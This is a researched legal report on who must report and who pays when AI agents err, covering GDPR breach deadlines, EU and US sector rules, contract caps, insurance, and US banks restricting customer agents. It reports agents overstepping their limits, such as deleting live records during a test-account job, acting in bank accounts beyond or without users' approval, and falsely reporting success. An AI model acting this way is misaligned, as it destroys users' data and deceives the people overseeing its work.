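The main European rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Its definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), covers leaks and also the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, if it results from a breach of security. This can happen without an outsider being involved or anyone seeing the data.

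The EDPB distinguishes three kinds of breach. In a confidentiality breach, someone sees data they shouldn't, as when an agent shares a folder of customer contracts with a supplier. In an integrity breach, data are changed without authorisation or by accident. The agent that overwrote a stranger's address on order 4471 caused a breach of this kind, though the shop would probably only have to note it in its own records. In an availability breach, data are destroyed or out of reach, as when an agent deletes a customer database.

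A temporary loss of access to personal data also counts as a breach under the GDPR. The EDPB reasons that Article 32 requires organisations to keep personal data available and to be able to restore access quickly, so an unplanned outage is a security failure, though planned maintenance is not.

A company would take a considerable risk if it stayed silent about a loss or disclosure of personal data on the grounds that its agent used a valid key within its permissions and so broke no security. The EDPB counts incidents from an organisation's own internal processing as breaches if they violate security principles, and Article 5 names protection against accidental loss as one of those principles. The company's argument does have some support in the wording, since *What is a personal data breach?*, from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), lists a violation of security rules as a separate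 condition from the loss or disclosure.

If an agent deletes a product catalogue or source code with no personal data in it, the company has had a security incident but not a personal data breach under the GDPR. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so a private person in Europe whose agent empties their inbox, as Summer Yue's began to do, does not have to report it to anyone.

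### Who must report, and when the clock starts

The GDPR assigns duties to controllers, which decide why and how personal data are used, and to processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Each must be a person, company, public authority or other body. Software is none of these, so the agent has no duties under the GDPR, and its actions count as those of whoever runs it.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A notice sent after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no number of hours for this.

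The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be well after the agent's action. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly, and the 72 hours do not start during that investigation.

If an agent falsely reports success, the controller may not become aware of a breach for days. The EDPB still expects controllers to have measures that detect breaches promptly, and ignoring the first warning may count as a failure to notify.

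The notice must describe what happened, the likely consequences, and the steps taken or planned. It must also name a contact person and, where possible, give the approximate number of people and records affected. The controller can send the details in stages. The log of the agent's commands is a better source for the number of records than the agent's own account.

### Thirty hours without records

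Suppose a Belgian company called Kalenda has 60 employees and a turnover of €8 million. It sells appointment software to 200 businesses, including medical clinics and gyms. On a Monday, it asks an agent to remove old test accounts, but the agent deletes every client's live records and Kalenda's own list of billing contacts instead. The records are back 30 hours later.

Each clinic decides what to record about its patients, so the clinic is the controller of those records and Kalenda is its processor. Gyms are likewise the controllers of their members' data. Kalenda is the controller of the data about its own billing contacts.

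| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent deletes the records | A breach has occurred, but no deadline runs yet |
| Monday, 10:40 | A clinic phones to say its patient list is empty | Kalenda has to investigate at once |
| Monday, 12:00 | Engineers confirm the deletion | Kalenda must tell its clients without undue delay; its own 72 hours start for the billing contacts |
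| Monday, 13:00 | Kalenda emails all 200 clients | The clients' 72 hours start |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Kalenda restores everything from a backup | The clients' deadline keeps running |
| Thursday, about 13:00 | | The clients' 72 hours end |

The clinic that phoned at 10:40 is a harder case because it could already see that its records were missing. The EDPB says that a controller is in principle aware of a breach once its processor has informed it, but an authority might decide that this clinic knew enough before Kalenda's email. The clinic would be safer counting its deadline from 10:40.

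Kalenda only has to establish that a breach has occurred before it writes to its clients, because judging the risk is the controller's job. If Kalenda waited until Wednesday, the clients' 72 hours would start later, but Kalenda would break its own duty to inform them promptly.

If patient records pass through the computers of the company that supplies the agent's model, that company is probably a further processor. Article 28 requires the clinics' written authorisation, either for that company specifically or for further processors in general. Under a general authorisation, Kalenda must tell the clinics about the addition so that they can object. If Kalenda connected the agent without the required authorisation or notice, it broke the GDPR before the agent deleted anything. Kalenda also stays fully liable to the clinics if the model company fails in its data protection duties.

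### What restoring the data changes

The same 30-hour outage can create different duties for different clients. The EDPB gives examples that fit the two ends of Kalenda's client list. A hospital whose medical records are unavailable for 30 hours after a cyber-attack must notify the authority and the patients. A media company that can't send its newsletter for several hours probably doesn't have to notify anyone.

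A clinic that treats urgent cases is in a similar position to the hospital. If its staff could not see allergies or medication on Monday afternoon, patients were at risk, even though the records were back on Tuesday. The comparison is not exact, because the hospital's patients also faced a privacy risk from the attacker, while the agent at Kalenda disclosed nothing. A gym whose members could not book a class can probably just record the incident, because the risk to them is slight. Many clients fall between the two. Among these, a physiotherapist who had a paper copy of the day's appointments has a much better case for not reporting than one who had to turn patients away.

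A backup helps most when the company can restore its data quickly. The EDPB describes a ransomware attack that encrypts all of a company's data but does nothing else. Without a backup, the company must notify the authority if people are likely to suffer consequences, but if it has one and restores the data "in good time", it need not notify the authority or the individuals. The EDPB does not say how many hours count as "in good time", and the two examples suggest that the limit depends on what people needed the data for.

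The quality of the backup matters too. If Kalenda's newest backup were three weeks old, the bookings made since then would be permanently lost unless someone could rebuild them, and the EDPB always treats permanent loss as an availability breach. If the restored records mixed up two patients' notes, there would also be an integrity breach, which could be more dangerous than the outage. Kalenda's clients therefore need to know which records were restored, and the date of the backup, before they can complete their assessment.

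After restoration on Tuesday afternoon, the clients still have about 45 of their 72 hours to notify. A clinic that already knows its patients were at risk should not use the remaining time, because it must notify without undue delay and 72 hours is the outer limit. It can send a short first notice on Monday and add the outcome later.

Patients must be told only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk to them. Under Article 34, this duty no longer applies if the controller has since made sure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller must make a public announcement instead of sending individual messages. In Kalenda's case, the clinics could not have written to their patients on Monday because the agent had deleted the addresses.

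Every client must document the breach, even if it concludes there was no risk and does not report it. The EDPB also recommends recording the reasons for not notifying.

### Safeguards that were inadequate before the accident

A client with nothing to report can still be investigated over its security. The EDPB notes that if an authority learns by other means of a ransomware attack after which the company restored its data, the authority may investigate whether the company's security met Article 32.

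Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It mentions the ability to restore access to data in a timely manner and regular testing of the security measures. A company in Europe that had never tried a full restore, as Alexey Grigorev had not before his accident, would find it difficult to show that it had tested these measures.

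Measures can be "appropriate" without being perfect, so one wrong deletion does not prove an infringement. Kalenda would have a good defence if it had given its agent access to test accounts only and the agent had reached the live records through a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Its defence would be weak if the agent had been working with a key to the whole production system, because a narrower key is usually easy to create. Kalenda would also need to explain why restoring the records took thirty hours, a delay that may be reasonable for gym bookings but far too long for patients' medication.

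The clinics share some of this duty, since Article 28 allows them to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. In practice, a small clinic can do little more than ask Kalenda whether agents can access patient records and how long a full restore takes. A clinic that never asked would be in a worse position than one that received a false answer.

### What the maximum fines mean

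Article 83 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two ceilings for fines. The maximum for breaking the duties on security, processors and notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the basic principles is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Because security is both a duty under Article 32 and one of the basic principles in Article 5, an authority could in theory apply the higher ceiling to weak safeguards. If the same or linked operations involve several infringements, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious one.

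The percentages determine the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the fixed amounts are higher. For Kalenda, 2% of turnover would be €160,000, so the legal maximum is €10 million, which is more than the company earns in a year. That maximum is not a forecast of the actual fine.

A fine must be proportionate, and an authority can choose another corrective measure instead. Under Article 83, the authority must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what kind of data was involved, and whether the organisation was negligent. It must also consider whether the organisation tried to limit the damage and whether it reported the infringement itself. For Kalenda, the prompt emails and the complete restoration would weigh in its favour, and the health data against it. Multiplying Kalenda's turnover by a percentage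 doesn't show how an authority would balance these factors.

### The proposed changes of 2026

These reporting rules may soon be loosened. On 21 October, EU member states announced that they had agreed a negotiating position on changes to data protection, privacy and cyber reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Each country would also set up a single entry point for reports under different EU laws.

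None of this is law yet. As of 24 November, negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An organisation whose agent deletes records today should therefore plan for 72 hours and the lower threshold.

The change in threshold would matter more to Kalenda's clients than the extra day. The urgent-care clinic would still have to report and the gym still would not, but the businesses in between, where there was some risk but not a high one, would no longer have to tell the authority. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported both changes in February, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. One drawback is that authorities would probably hear about fewer mistakes by agents, when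 little is known about how common such mistakes are.

A smaller change, a common template for breach notices, is further along. The EDPB adopted the template on 10 June and consulted on it until 5 August, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a page from the security vendor Bright Defense. A standard form could save time for a processor like Kalenda, whose clients may all need the same facts at once.

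### Other reporting deadlines

The same mistake can also trigger other reporting deadlines, depending on the industry and country. In Europe, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, and the NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital services. In the United States, the SEC's 2023 disclosure rule covers listed companies, and the health privacy law HIPAA has its own breach notification rule. The triggers differ between these rules, and the table gives their main deadlines as originally adopted.

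| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident affecting a financial firm's IT systems | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware; an interim report within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the interim one |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after the fuller notice |
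| SEC | A cybersecurity incident that the company decides is material to investors | Four business days after that decision |
| HIPAA | Unpermitted access to, or use or disclosure of, unprotected health information | Notice to patients within 60 days of discovery; to the health department at the same time if 500 or more people are affected |

Accidents can count under all four. DORA defines an incident partly as an event the firm did not plan, and NIS2 covers any event that compromises data or services. The SEC's definition refers to an "unauthorized occurrence". When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that this includes accidents, even if there is no sign of malicious activity, so a mistake by an agent with valid permissions can qualify. A listed company whose agent exposes customer data therefore has to assess whether the exposure is material.

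The SEC's four-day deadline starts when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Materiality depends on how much the incident matters to investors. If an agent wiped out a large retailer's order system for a week, that could well be material, whereas the same outage at a minor subsidiary might not be.

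HIPAA differs most from the GDPR. Its notification rule covers health information that someone obtains, uses or discloses without permission, so an American clinic may have no breach to report if an agent deletes patient records and nobody sees them. HIPAA's separate security rule still requires the clinic to keep backups and a plan for restoring data. The same deletion would be a breach by definition under the GDPR, so a company that works in both the US and Europe can't use one checklist.

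Kalenda could also fall under NIS2, because it has more than 50 employees and its online software can count as a cloud service. It would then have to send the national authority an early warning by about Tuesday noon, four hours before the records came back. This warning would be separate from anything its clients send to the data protection authority. The exact duties depend on how each member state wrote the directive into its own law.

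A mistake with money may not trigger any of these. If an agent pays the wrong supplier through a system that works normally, the company may lose a large sum without any system failure or data leak. It may still have to report the loss under ordinary accounting or financial rules.

### The EU AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but its strictest rules depend on what a system is used for. A system counts as high-risk if, for example, a company uses it to select or dismiss staff, or to judge whether a person can have credit. An agent isn't high-risk merely because it can act without supervision. The personnel agent that dismissed an employee would probably count as high-risk, but the agents that deleted databases at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club normally wouldn't, because they were doing ordinary technical work.

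Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers before using such a system on them.

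Several of these duties would help after an accident. An engineer trying to find out why the personnel agent dismissed someone needs the log, and many organisations keep such logs for less time than these duties require. The value of the oversight duty is harder to judge, because a manager who has the authority to stop the agent but sees only its final message may satisfy an inspector without being able to prevent the mistake.

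These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) described the provisional agreement in May, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. A company whose personnel agent dismisses the wrong employee before December 2027 still has to answer for it under employment and data protection law.

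### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have so far mostly explained how existing duties apply to agents. In December 2025, FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that agents may act without a person's approval, go beyond the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to require a human decision, how to monitor an agent's access to systems, and how to record its actions. Brokers already had to supervise their business, and this advice covers how to do so when they use agents.

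In January 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which set out early thinking rather than formal guidance. Its main legal point was that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. That rules out the defence that the agent made the decision, but it leaves open how companies in a chain should divide the responsibility.

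Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave more practical detail in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published the same month. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance, making named people accountable, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people who approve many requests tend to trust the system too much.

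Article 32 of the GDPR makes the state of the art one factor in judging security, so a European authority could still cite published recommendations like these when deciding whether a company's safeguards were appropriate. A firm that let an agent delete production data without any approval step would have trouble arguing in late 2026 that nobody had foreseen the danger.

### The record of enforcement

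There is no clear public example of a regulator fining an organisation for an ordinary mistake by an autonomous AI agent. The published accounts of the accidents at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club, Replit and Meta do not mention a fine. A regulator may have issued such a fine without publishing the decision, or published a decision that describes weak access controls but does not mention the agent that exposed them.

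The absence of fines is only weak evidence that regulators will be lenient. Most of the documented accidents happened in 2026, and such investigations often take more than a year. Several also ended with the data restored, which leaves less harm for an authority to act on. Knight Capital's penalty shows that a regulator can punish missing controls after an automated error, but it came under a rule written for brokers and followed a far larger loss than any of these accidents caused.

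For Kalenda, the cost of complying is easier to estimate than a fine. If each of its 200 clients spends three hours assessing the breach, recording it and deciding whether to report it, that comes to 600 hours, or €36,000 at €60 an hour. The clients would have to do most of this work even if the backup restored every record and no authority opened a case.

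## Who bears the loss

A loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a law or a contract moves it to someone else. Kalenda, the invented Belgian company from earlier, had an agent that deleted its clients' records for 30 hours. If each of its 200 clients lost €1,200 in profit from missed appointments and paid €300 in overtime, their losses would total €300,000. The clients will claim from Kalenda, and Kalenda may claim from the company that sold it the agent, from its host or from its insurer. Each claimant needs a legal basis, and the other side usually has a contract term that blocks or reduces the claim.

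### When an agent's act counts as its user's

An AI agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so the law has to attribute its acts to a person or a company. For contracts in the United States, the main rule is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step, which includes a simple web shop. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. If an agent orders 40 office chairs instead of four, its user can't escape the contract merely because no human saw the order.

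Section 10 offers limited protection against errors. It lets an individual undo a transaction after making an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods and have gained nothing from them. A person who mistakenly types 40 on a website with no confirmation page may qualify. If the person's own AI agent typed 40, the rule probably doesn't apply, because the individual made no error in dealing with the website. A website that showed a confirmation page also gave a chance to correct the order, even if only the agent processed that page. Section 10 leaves such cases to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

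The leading case on mistakes in automated trades is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its software off from prices on other exchanges. B2C2's program then had too few current prices, so it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing out other customers' positions, bought ether at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

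A party can sometimes cancel a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. Because programs made these trades, the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. He had chosen the extreme price as a precaution for a market with too few orders, without foreseeing this mistake or planning to exploit it. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge of five, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a blunder at once.

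The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they did only what their programmers had set them to do. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to a language model, since nobody chose 40 chairs in advance. A court might instead ask what the deployer knew when it set up the agent, or what the seller could see. The order for 40 chairs would probably stand under either test, because it looks normal to the seller. A seller whose staff noticed an absurd price and shipped the goods anyway would be in a weaker position.

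Companies can also be held liable for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

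The decision binds no other court, and its legal basis requires a false statement that someone relied on. It would help a customer who spent money because a shop's agent wrongly promised a refund. A clinic whose records an agent deleted did not rely on a statement, so it needs another basis, such as breach of contract or negligence. The clinic could still cite the tribunal's rejection of the idea that a company can treat its software as a separate party. That idea seems no stronger when the software acts than when it answers a question.

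### From the clients to Kalenda

The main claims after the deletion, and the usual obstacles to them, are these:

| Claim | Legal basis | What can stop or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Client against Kalenda | Breach of contract, negligence | Exclusion of lost profits; liability cap |
| Patient against the clinic or Kalenda | Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR | The patient must prove an infringement and actual damage |
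| Kalenda against the vendor of the agent | Breach of contract | "As is" clause; exclusion of lost data; liability cap |
| Vendor against the model developer | Breach of contract | Similar terms in their own contract |
| Kalenda against its host | A broken promise about backups or deletion | Customer's duty to keep backups; credits as the only remedy |
| Kalenda against its insurer | The policy | Definition of the insured event; AI exclusion; deductible |

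If Kalenda's contract excludes lost profits and a court upholds that term, Kalenda owes its clients €60,000 for the overtime, and they bear the other €240,000. If the court rejects it, Kalenda owes the full €300,000. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such terms when the provider was grossly negligent. The clients would argue that Kalenda was grossly negligent in giving an agent a key to every live record for a job on test accounts.

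The patients signed nothing with Kalenda, so its contract with the clinic can't limit their rights. Article 82 covers distress as well as financial loss. Most patients would have little to claim after a 30-hour outage, but one who received the wrong medication would have a serious case.

### From Kalenda to its suppliers

Suppose Kalenda used Claude Code. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 supply the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging whether an output is suitable for use. They exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, and cap Anthropic's liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Kalenda pays €40 a month for each of 20 programmers, the cap is €9,600. Kalenda would have to find at least €50,400 of the €60,000 elsewhere, even if it proved that the agent was at fault.

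The same terms promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the model's output. This promise does not cover a customer whose agent deleted the wrong records, though a buyer who sees the word "indemnity" could easily take it for general protection.

Many coding tools run on a model that the tool's vendor buys from a developer. Kalenda then normally has no contract with the developer and has to claim through the vendor. OpenAI's business terms, published in 2025, also exclude indirect losses and cap each side's liability at 12 months' fees. The vendor may spend millions a year on the model, so its claim against the developer has a high cap. But the vendor can recover from the developer only what it owes Kalenda, so the high cap doesn't increase Kalenda's small claim. Both developers often revise their terms, and the version the customer accepted applies.

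A direct negligence claim against the developer would avoid the contract terms but would be hard to win. Kalenda would have to identify a specific fault in the model and show that it caused the deletion, and the developer would reply that Kalenda chose the agent's permissions. American courts also often reject negligence claims between businesses when the only harm is financial.

Because the host carried out a valid request, a customer who wants to recover the loss from the host needs to show that it broke a promise, such as a documented grace period. This is true even though a host's design can make the damage far worse, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Hosting terms commonly make customers responsible for backups and compensate for outages with credits against future bills.

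These caps have a reasonable justification. A vendor charging €40 a month doesn't know whether a customer will connect the agent to a hobby project or to medical records, and unlimited liability would raise the price for both. But the vendor sees failures across thousands of customers and can often fix a recurring one more cheaply than customers can guard against it. A cap of one year's fees gives the vendor little financial reason to fix such failures, beyond the fear of losing business. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a company of Kalenda's size usually accepts the standard one.

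### What the new EU product liability rules cover

For private individuals in the EU, some of these contract terms will soon matter less. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even without proof of carelessness, and they can't exclude this liability by contract.

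The damage must be of a kind that the directive covers:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

Kalenda and its clients cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the records were business data. A parent whose agent deletes the family photographs may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. The directive's recitals exclude data used even partly for work, so an inbox with both private and professional mail is probably not covered. Under the recitals, a person who can restore the data free of charge, for example from a backup, has also not necessarily suffered any loss.

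The directive does not cover leaks of private data in themselves or purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong person. The claimant must also show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or people are entitled to expect. One wrong deletion may not prove a defect, especially if the instruction was vague. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in technically complex cases, which should help claimants who have no access to the model's logs. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a person harmed by a free agent such as OpenClaw might have to claim against the company that sold access to the model.

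### Which insurance might respond

Whether a standard business insurance policy covers an agent's mistake depends on how it defines the insured event, because none was written with such mistakes in mind. Professional liability cover for technology firms best fits the clients' claims against Kalenda, because it insures against failures in the service. With a deductible of €25,000, the insurer would pay €35,000 of the €60,000.

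Cyber insurance can pay for restoring data and for lost income. Some policies require unauthorised access or an attack, and an insurer could argue that an agent's use of a valid key was neither. Others add "system failure" cover for accidental outages, which suits an agent's mistake much better. Crime insurance mainly covers theft and fraud, so it would probably not pay if a company's own agent sent money to the wrong supplier. General liability insurance covers injury and damage to physical property, which does not include electronic data under the standard American form.

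In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers, made available the best-known AI exclusions, which apply to generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add it. It applies to general liability policies, which mostly would not have paid for a deleted database anyway, so it matters more to a company whose agent controls machinery or writes its advertising.

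An exclusion in professional liability cover would hurt a firm like Kalenda far more. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that bars claims based on almost any use of AI. A company that lets agents work on its live systems should check for such wording at every renewal, since one sentence can remove the cover it relies on.

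Some insurers now sell the cover that others exclude. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 under the name aiSure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, combines policies with an audit standard. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

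An insurance policy that pays when an AI tool falls short of its expected performance suits a gradual decline better than a single disaster. A tool whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% has clearly missed the standard, but an agent that handles 99.9% of its tasks correctly and then deletes the customer database may still meet it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the policy covers a single wrong action, and whether it covers the company's own loss as well as claims by others.

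### Agents in customers' bank accounts

In October and November 2026, who pays for an agent's mistake became an issue for ordinary bank customers in the United States. In September, Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its user. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab took similar steps within the week, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money.

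On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents operating in customers' accounts. Most of these customers had given an agent their username and password, which the banks' terms usually forbid. Axios also found signs that agents had acted without users' approval, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy*. One agent called a bank to complain without asking the account holder first.

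There is little evidence of financial harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said most of the activity looked like customers sharing logins with agents they had chosen, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack.

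Most of the banks still allow read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and spending through an approved connection but not move money. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

JPMorgan Chase's new terms bar outside services from using a customer's login, and treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised whatever it does. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* dates the terms to 27 October, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. "There's a liability transfer," Dimon said. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally Bank emailed customers in November to warn that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses. Citi gave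 a similar warning on its website and in its app.

Citi's updated agreement makes customers responsible for what a third-party agent does in their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. This responsibility does not extend to Citi's own AI tools. From 19 December, PNC's new terms bar customers from authorising an outside agent to start a payment without the bank's consent, according to Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*.

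Wells Fargo allows outside agents but puts the risk on the customer. From 24 November, the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The clause also covers actions that exceed the authority the customer gave, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Customers must withdraw that authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the agent carries on even though the customer can prove it received the order to stop.

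The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for a human delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits that. The clause on AI agents extends this responsibility to transactions made by software.

### Never authorised, or authorised and wrong

A bank's terms can't override the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the federal law that protects personal accounts, or Regulation E, which sets out the detailed rules. According to Dayen's *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* (2021), a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later normally loses at most $500, provided they do so within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

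A transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The regulation makes an exception, very important for agents, when the customer has given someone the means of access, such as a password. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority given, as a family member or co-worker might.

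Under these rules, the likely results are:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the login and moves money | The bank, above the $50 or $500 limit |
| The customer gives an agent the login and asks it to pay $900 in rent; it sends $9,000 | The customer |
| The customer gives an agent the full login but tells it only to read the balance; it moves money | Probably the customer, though this is open to dispute |
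| The customer tells the bank to block the agent; the bank fails to do so and the agent pays someone | The bank |
| A fraudster tricks the customer into giving the login to a fake agent | The bank, above the limit, under official guidance of June 2021 |

The third case is the closest to what the banks say they fear. In a hypothetical from Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, a customer asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and the agent moves money from a bank account to complete the purchase. The customer never agreed to that transfer, but handed over the login and received the goods, which counts as a benefit.

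The exception's wording leaves a gap because it refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the company behind the agent as the person who received the login, or it could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, in which case the customer started the transfer. Both readings put the loss on the customer. There may be a third reading, and Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial services attorneys expect these questions to lead to litigation.

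Customers can use the Act to challenge the new terms. A contract can't waive the rights the Act grants, and in a dispute the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation is hard to reconcile with that burden of proof. For a personal account, notifying the bank should be enough to end its right to treat the agent's transfers as authorised, whatever else the agreement requires. Business accounts don't have these protections, so the bank's contract matters much more for them.

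### The case for each side

Banks have a fair argument that customers should pay. The customer chose the agent, instructed it and gave it a password with full access. The bank had no say in this and, as the National Law Review points out, its systems can't distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer. If banks had to refund every loss from a misunderstood instruction, customers would have little reason to be careful, and those who never use an agent would help pay for the losses of those who do.

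Customers can answer that the bank is far better than they are at spotting and delaying an unusual payment. Someone who uses an assistant to pay bills can't test how it behaves when a payment fails. Banks could also offer agents a connection with spending limits, and a bank that refuses to do so is partly responsible for customers sharing passwords instead. The bank may be refusing partly to protect its income, since even an agent that never makes a mistake could move idle cash to an account that pays more interest. The Paypers cites an estimate by Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on deposits that now earn no interest would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

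When an agent misreads a clear instruction, the case for bearing the loss is strongest for the AI company, because it designed the agent and can see the same error across many users. But the company's own terms protect it best. The dispute over who pays has been mostly between banks and their customers.

It would be sensible for each loss to fall on the party that had control over what went wrong. If a bank offers a connection with limits and a customer shares a password anyway, the customer should bear most of the loss. If an agent gets past a limit that the bank promised to enforce, the bank should pay. Citi's decision to leave its own tools out of its new liability clause is consistent with that. If an AI company's agent gets a clear instruction wrong, the company should pay. American law provides for the first two to some extent, but the third depends largely on a contract that the AI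 company wrote.

### Cards and shops

A different federal law covers credit cards and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It has a similar gap, because use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority counts as authorised. A cardholder who gives an agent the card number will probably have to pay if it orders the wrong chairs.

A card company can promise more than the law requires. Kiplinger says American Express is currently the only credit card provider to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article gives no maximum amount, exclusions or deadline for a claim. The value of the protection depends on these terms, and particularly on whether it covers any agent or only those American Express has approved. A cardholder should get the terms from the company before relying on the protection to let an agent spend.

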